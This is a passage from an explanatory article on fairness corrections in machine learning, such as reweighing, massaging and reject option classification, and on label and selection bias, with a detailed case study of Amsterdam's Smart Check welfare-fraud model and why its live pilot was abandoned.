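A model that predicts every student's result correctly now shows a 33-point gap in selection rates. Reweighing gives the men who passed a weight of 1.5 and the men who failed a weight of 0.75, so that each set counts as 45 people. It reverses these weights for women, which makes passing and failing equally common in both groups again. Massaging would instead change the labels of 15 men who failed and 15 women who passed. Since all 30 labels were correct, massaging would add label bias to data that had none.

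The experiment's results were consistent with this example. Under malicious selection in OULADstem, reweighing and deleting the sex attribute improved both accuracy and fairness on the original data, but on the biased test accuracy fell and the gap in selection rates did not narrow. Massaging and the version of reject option classification aimed at equal selection rates closed the gap on the biased test by creating a real one against women.

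This table shows how well each correction brought models back towards the results of a model trained on the original data. It omits random selection, which had little effect.

| Correction | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Helped | Nearly full recovery | Nearly full recovery |
| Massaging | Helped | Much new unfairness | Much new unfairness |
| Deleting sex | Helped | Nearly full recovery | Nearly full recovery |
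| Equalized odds | No help or harm | No help or harm | No help or harm |
| Calibrated equalized odds | No help or harm | Much new unfairness | Much new unfairness |
| Reject option, equal selection rates | Nearly full recovery | Much new unfairness | Much new unfairness |
| Reject option, equal recall | Mixed | Mixed | Much new unfairness |
| Reject option, average gap | Mixed | Mixed | No help or harm |

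Self-selection removes low-scoring men, so those who remain look better than men overall. Massaging and reject option classification change decisions only in men's favour or against women, so they make this error worse. Reweighing can shift decisions in either direction.

Reweighing is the safest choice in the table for a developer who does not know which bias is present. However, Legast and colleagues tested each bias only on its own, and reweighing did less well when Wick and colleagues combined label and selection bias. Deleting the sex feature did equally well here, but Legast and colleagues expect it to work less well where sex is easier to infer from the other features.

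Selection bias often distorted the evaluation more than it harmed the model. With thousands of students and informative features, even self-selection barely affected predictions for the original population. It did more harm in the small datasets, and in the large ones after the researchers removed the most informative features. Label bias was harmful throughout, which agrees with Ceccon and colleagues' findings.

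Legast and colleagues found that several corrections improved both fairness and accuracy, but a correction can do this only if it suits the bias and there is enough bias to correct. When the equalized-odds method narrowed gaps on the original data, it usually lost accuracy there too. Reject option classification aimed at equal selection rates also reduced accuracy on StudentBalanced when there was little label bias. Their conclusion that there is no trade-off when fairness and accuracy are both measured without bias is therefore too broad.

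### When base rates really differ

The experiment assumes that the original records are correct and that men and women do equally well. Small gaps in pass rates support only the second assumption. If boys had learned more than girls but teachers marked the boys down, the pass rates could be equal and the labels still wrong. Legast and colleagues reply that the comparison is still a valid study of what happens when a given starting point is distorted. That is reasonable, but the comparison does not show that any real dataset was distorted in the same way.

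The assumption that the groups are equal matters more. Legast and colleagues left the Student dataset out of their comparison of corrections because its 5.7-point gap between groups was too large. The recorded gap in rearrest rates between Black and white defendants in Broward County was 12 points, and the gap between men and women in rates of high income in the Adult dataset is 20 points.

If the manager's records in the opening example were right, only one person in group B would be qualified. The model that selects three people from B would then make two real mistakes, and its measured accuracy of 80 percent would be its true accuracy. The developer would see the same figures as before.

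Real differences and label bias can also occur together. Suppose 50 percent of group A is qualified and 40 percent of group B, but the records understate B's rate. One model reproduces the records, and another selects 50 percent of both groups, choosing as well as possible. These are their errors among 100 people in group B:

| Recorded rate in group B | Errors when reproducing the records | Errors with equal selection rates |
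|---|---|---|
| 40% (no label bias) | 0 | 10 |
| 35% | 5 | 10 |
| 30% | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 |

Equal selection rates improve accuracy only when the records understate group B's rate by more than the real difference between the groups. Wick and colleagues found this pattern in COMPAS data when they left the base rates unequal. Corrections lowered accuracy against the unbiased labels when label bias was low, but raised it once label bias was high enough.

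People may also use "a fair world" to mean either the present world with accurate records or a world in which past discrimination never happened. If poorer schools left some applicants in group B less prepared, their true labels today are lower, though they might have been equal had the past been fairer. An employer may have good reasons to select more of them and train them, but should not expect the prediction errors to disappear.

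### Finding out without clean labels

The most direct way to find out which case applies is to recheck some of the labels. Suppose an employer's records list 200 people in group B as qualified and 800 as unqualified. The employer picks 100 of the 800 at random, and assessors who do not know their group examine them more thoroughly. If 25 turn out to be qualified, about 200 of the 800 probably are, and the true base rate is about 40 percent instead of 20. With a sample of 100, the number of qualified people among the 800 could plausibly be anywhere from 130 to 270. The employer should also check people recorded as qualified, and do the same for group A, whose labels may be wrong too. As with the health-cost model, other records may already contain a better measure of the outcome.

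This is impossible when the decision itself prevented the outcome, since nobody knows whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) proposes adding some randomness to decisions. The paper examines models that predict laboratory results so that doctors can skip unnecessary tests. Once doctors follow the model, the skipped tests produce no labels. In simulations, randomising some of the alerts and weighting the observed results recovered the models' true performance. A lender could similarly approve a random 50 of 1,000 applicants below its cut-off and count each as 20 people. If 30 of the 50 repay, about 600 of the 1,000 would have. This fills in missing labels but does not correct false ones, and the lender pays for the defaults.

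The pattern of the recorded outcomes can also give a clue. Favier and colleagues showed that if bias depends only on a person's group and true label, label bias and selection bias change the data differently. When records mislabel a share ν of a group's positives,

recorded chance = (1 − ν) × true chance

When positives are missing from the data instead, the odds (the chance of a positive label divided by the chance of a negative one) shrink by the same factor for everyone in the group. These are the results when half of the positives are affected:

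| True chance of a positive outcome | Recorded, if half are mislabelled | Recorded, if half are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% |
| 99% | 50% | 98% |

If group A's records are accurate and people with the same features have the same true chance in both groups, group A's rates can serve as the true rates for both. When even the strongest candidates in group B have a recorded rate of only about half, mislabelling is a better explanation than people missing from the data. But a real difference between the groups that the features don't capture could produce the same pattern, so the check can rule out some explanations but can't prove mislabelling.

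If none of these checks settles the question, a developer can test whether the answer would change the decision. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) describes software that adds chosen amounts of bias to a dataset and shows whether a correction recovers the original model. Its first case study tests Blum and Stangl's theory this way. A lender could run such a test on its own records under several assumptions about the share of wrong labels and the real difference between groups. If a correction improves accuracy under every plausible combination, the lender can adopt it without knowing the exact amount of bias. If the result differs between 5 and 10 percent wrong labels, the lender should pay for a larger sample of checked labels before deciding.

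## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

A correction that works on past records can fail when an organisation uses the model on new people. In the public programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, separate thresholds kept gaps small from one period to the next. Amsterdam's correction to Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, failed in live use. Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged too many people with foreign nationalities. The city reweighed the training data, and the gap nearly disappeared. In a live pilot in 2023, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often instead, and the city abandoned it.

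Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the main article, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group.

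Amsterdam had reason to be careful because the Dutch tax authorities and other agencies had a poor record with such models. In a national scandal over childcare benefits, the government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official. Smart Check, the city's model, would take over the caseworker's first selection, and the city hoped to find more errors with fewer investigations. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt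 collection. People who receive too much must repay it, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing such debts as the project's main aim.

### Training on past investigations

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The label was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that staff could interpret it in different ways. If staff judged the same mistake more harshly in a non-Dutch person's application, the model would learn that bias.

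The training records also had selection bias, because they covered only people whom staff had decided to investigate. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

The choice of whom to investigate can mislead a model even when every investigation reaches the right conclusion. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 50 in each group have made a serious error. Caseworkers investigate 100 of the Dutch applicants and 80 of the non-Dutch applicants, and find 40 errors in each group. Among the people investigated, 40 percent of the Dutch and 50 percent of the non-Dutch applicants made an error. A model trained on these records will learn that non-Dutch applicants are riskier, although the rates differ because caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds.

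Smart Check used 15 features. They covered people's housing, income, assets and previous benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national register of government algorithms (the Algorithm Register). The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. But Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) point out in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* that every possible feature is related to protected attributes to some degree.

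The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a number for each feature and adds the numbers up. Suppose an applicant gets +0.5 for the number of addresses on file, +0.3 for assets, −0.4 for previous benefits and zero for everything else. The total is 0.4, which the model converts to a risk score of 0.60. Smart Check flagged applications with a score above 0.56, so it would flag this one. Staff can see how much each feature contributed, but they can't easily see why training gave a feature that number. Meuwese and colleagues also found no explanation of why the city needed machine learning instead of simpler written rules.

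### The choice of fairness measure

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It therefore chose to equalise the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the original model, before any correction. The last two rows of this table follow from them.

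| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Base rate (investigation-worthy) | 47% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 58% |

The model was nearly equally accurate for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but among those who had done nothing wrong, it flagged non-Dutch applicants 1.7 times as often. It was also weak, since flagging every non-Dutch applicant would have been right 60 percent of the time, slightly more often than the model was.

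Dutch people fared worse under the original model by one measure, the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong. The city thought this measure gave too much weight to the efficiency of investigations and too little to their effect on vulnerable groups.

Even when the false positive share is equal, innocent people in one group can be more likely to be flagged than those in the other. In these data, 53 percent of Dutch applicants and 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong. If the model had wrongly flagged 14 percent of each group, its false positive rate would have been 26 percent for Dutch applicants (14 / 53) and 35 percent for non-Dutch applicants (14 / 40).

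### Reweighing by nationality

The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 percent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

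The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, the opposite of the model's pattern. This fits the example in which caseworkers investigate Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, but it does not prove that the model's bias arose that way.

The team then reweighted the training data by nationality, giving less weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western nationality. Afterwards, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and Dutch and non-Dutch people were equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

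After reweighing, the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Its false positive rate had been higher for full-time parents than for people without children, and reweighing widened that gap, which the city had not checked for. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially.

The impossibility results rule out only complete equality on several measures at once. Lighthouse Reports goes further in its comparison to whack-a-mole, arguing that narrowing one gap must always widen another. But the original model flagged non-Dutch people more often and also had a higher false positive rate for them, so flagging fewer of them could narrow both gaps.

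In internal tests, the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. This comparison with people does not show how much the correction reduced the model's accuracy. The city was encouraged and stated in the register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

### The live pilot

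The pilot ran from April to August 2023, according to the city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam, though Lighthouse Reports says it began in June. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. An employee checked each flagged application before anyone investigated it, so a wrong flag did not always lead to an investigation. A second employee carried out any investigation, and someone from another department made the final decision.

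The table shows whom each method wrongly flagged more often.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch people | Women |
| Original model, tests | Non-Dutch people | Men |
| Reweighed model, tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighed model, pilot | Dutch people | Women |

In the pilot, women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. Its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' were.

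The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but could not determine whether it discriminated. This is hard to reconcile with the journalists' account, in which the model flagged more applicants with the same success rate, because that would produce more false positives. The city and the journalists must have counted differently or compared the model with different periods.

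It is also unclear whether the pilot compared the model and caseworkers on the same applications. According to the article published by the Pulitzer Center, a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model when the pilot began. But Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, which would have made that comparison impossible.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city council accepted the alderman's decision on 17 April 2024. The city roughly estimated the project's cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

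### Why the bias changed direction

The city used the reweighed model in both the tests and the pilot, so the correction alone cannot explain why the results differed. This is clearest for the reversal between men and women, because the city had corrected only for nationality. Either the applicants were different, staff judged them differently, or some of the change was due to chance.

The training data certainly differed from the applications in the pilot. If investigation-worthy cases make up a share τ of the training data but only a share π of new applications, and the two sets are otherwise alike, the real probability *p* for someone with a risk score *s* is given by

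*p* / (1 − *p*) = *s* / (1 − *s*) × [π / (1 − π)] / [τ / (1 − τ)]

With τ at 50 percent and π at 7 percent, a person scoring at the cut-off of 0.56 has only about a 9 percent chance of being worth investigating. To flag only people with a better than even chance, the city would have had to raise the cut-off to about 0.93. The real share was probably not exactly 7 percent, since caseworkers missed cases and flagged people wrongly, but the calculation shows why a cut-off that suited the training data could flag far too many people.

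Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cut-off was too low and could easily have been raised. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags but not necessarily closed the gaps between groups, because a higher cut-off changes each group's error rates by different amounts. The city would therefore have had to test the model for bias again.

Reweighing may also have overcorrected. In the example with 1,000 applicants from each group, the real error rates are equal and the groups differ only in who was investigated. Reweighing removes that difference from the training data. But if other features make non-Dutch applicants look riskier or safer than the non-Dutch people who were investigated, a correction that balances the old records can be wrong for new applicants. Wick and colleagues found a similar overcorrection when they reweighed unrepresentative data.

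Small numbers make it difficult to choose between these explanations. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, or 10 percent. If the rate for women was 22 percent higher, the model wrongly flagged about 98 of them. The difference is 2.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.9 to 5.3, so it could easily be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 20 percent of the men, the same relative difference would be much less likely to be due to chance. The city's conclusion that its bias test was inconclusive is therefore reasonable. The same caution applies to the earlier tests that seemed to show the correction had worked.

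When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighed model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they supported the same conclusions.

Reweighing can shift errors onto another group even without these problems. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 datasets with accurate labels. In one set-up, a minority made up a fifth of the population, and 13.5 percent of its members had the outcome, compared with 10 percent of the majority. Reweighing narrowed the gap in recall between the two groups, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's recall fell by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority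 members, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

In medicine, those missed cases are patients who do not get care, whereas in a fraud check they are people who avoid an investigation but may have to repay benefits later. The simulations cannot explain Amsterdam's reversal, because Ionescu and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same simulated population.

Correcting for one attribute leaves a further risk, which Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, raised before the pilot. A model can be equal by nationality and by sex and still treat some combinations unequally. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of four groups:

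| | Wrongly flagged men | Wrongly flagged women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Non-Dutch | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Every total is equal, but non-Dutch women are twice as likely as Dutch women to be wrongly flagged. De Zwart argued that the city could correct this and still leave a bias against, for example, migrant women in certain postcodes. Dividing the groups further also leaves fewer people in each, which makes such biases harder to detect.

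The city had some warning that fairness corrections might disappoint. In 2020 Joosje Goedhart, a master's student, compared several of them in a study at the City of Amsterdam. De Ree reports in *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* that Goedhart concluded that the corrections do not always work as promised, and that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the data. Reweighing changed how much each past investigation counted, but it could not add data about people whom caseworkers had never investigated.

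### Objections to any such model

Some critics had objections that better data would not have resolved. In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city to stop the project. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so analysing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate. The city removed age from the model in response to the council's criticism but continued the project.

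In his advice to the city in November 2023, De Zwart objected more broadly that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He also questions whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what people will do in future. He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

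The pilot supports his doubts about usefulness, since the model was little better than caseworkers at finding problems. The pilot cannot settle the wider objection, which would apply even to an accurate model. Amnesty International still makes that objection. In June 2026 it called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and asked public bodies to stop using them before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

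In an October 2023 letter to the city's audit office, the municipal government acknowledged the risk of bias but opposed a general ban on algorithms (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). But in March 2025, Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again.

### Returning to caseworkers

After the city ended the project, caseworkers made the selection again, though the city's test had found them biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that ending the project was also a decision with consequences for applicants. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people should be held to a lower standard than a model when nobody had systematically tried to correct their bias. The city promised a report on bias in human decisions but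 had postponed it several times by June 2025.

Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always thought so, but she did not see this as a reason to accept the model. A city should correct a biased human process whether or not it also builds an algorithm, and Amsterdam could have used its measurements of caseworkers' errors to retrain staff or revise their instructions.

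In October 2026, Dutch news media reported on an internal analysis at the national benefits agency, UWV, which found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the agency's board had had the analysis since December and that the social affairs minister asked for a thorough investigation. This pattern is the opposite of the one among Amsterdam's caseworkers, so one office's results don't reliably predict another's.

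Meuwese and colleagues take a position between the critics and the officials. They are all involved with Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation whose expert committee considers risk profiling of welfare recipients acceptable under strict conditions. The committee wants governments to combine algorithms with manual selection and random samples. Meuwese and colleagues add that anyone testing an algorithm for bias should also test the manual alternative.

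Random samples would have addressed the main weakness in Smart Check's training data, because they include people whom neither caseworkers nor a model would suspect. The city could also have used them to compare both methods on the same applicants. But if 7 percent of applications deserve investigation, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 70 of them, and the other 930 applicants would be checked unnecessarily. A city could reduce that burden with lighter checks, such as examining documents it already holds instead of summoning people or visiting their homes.
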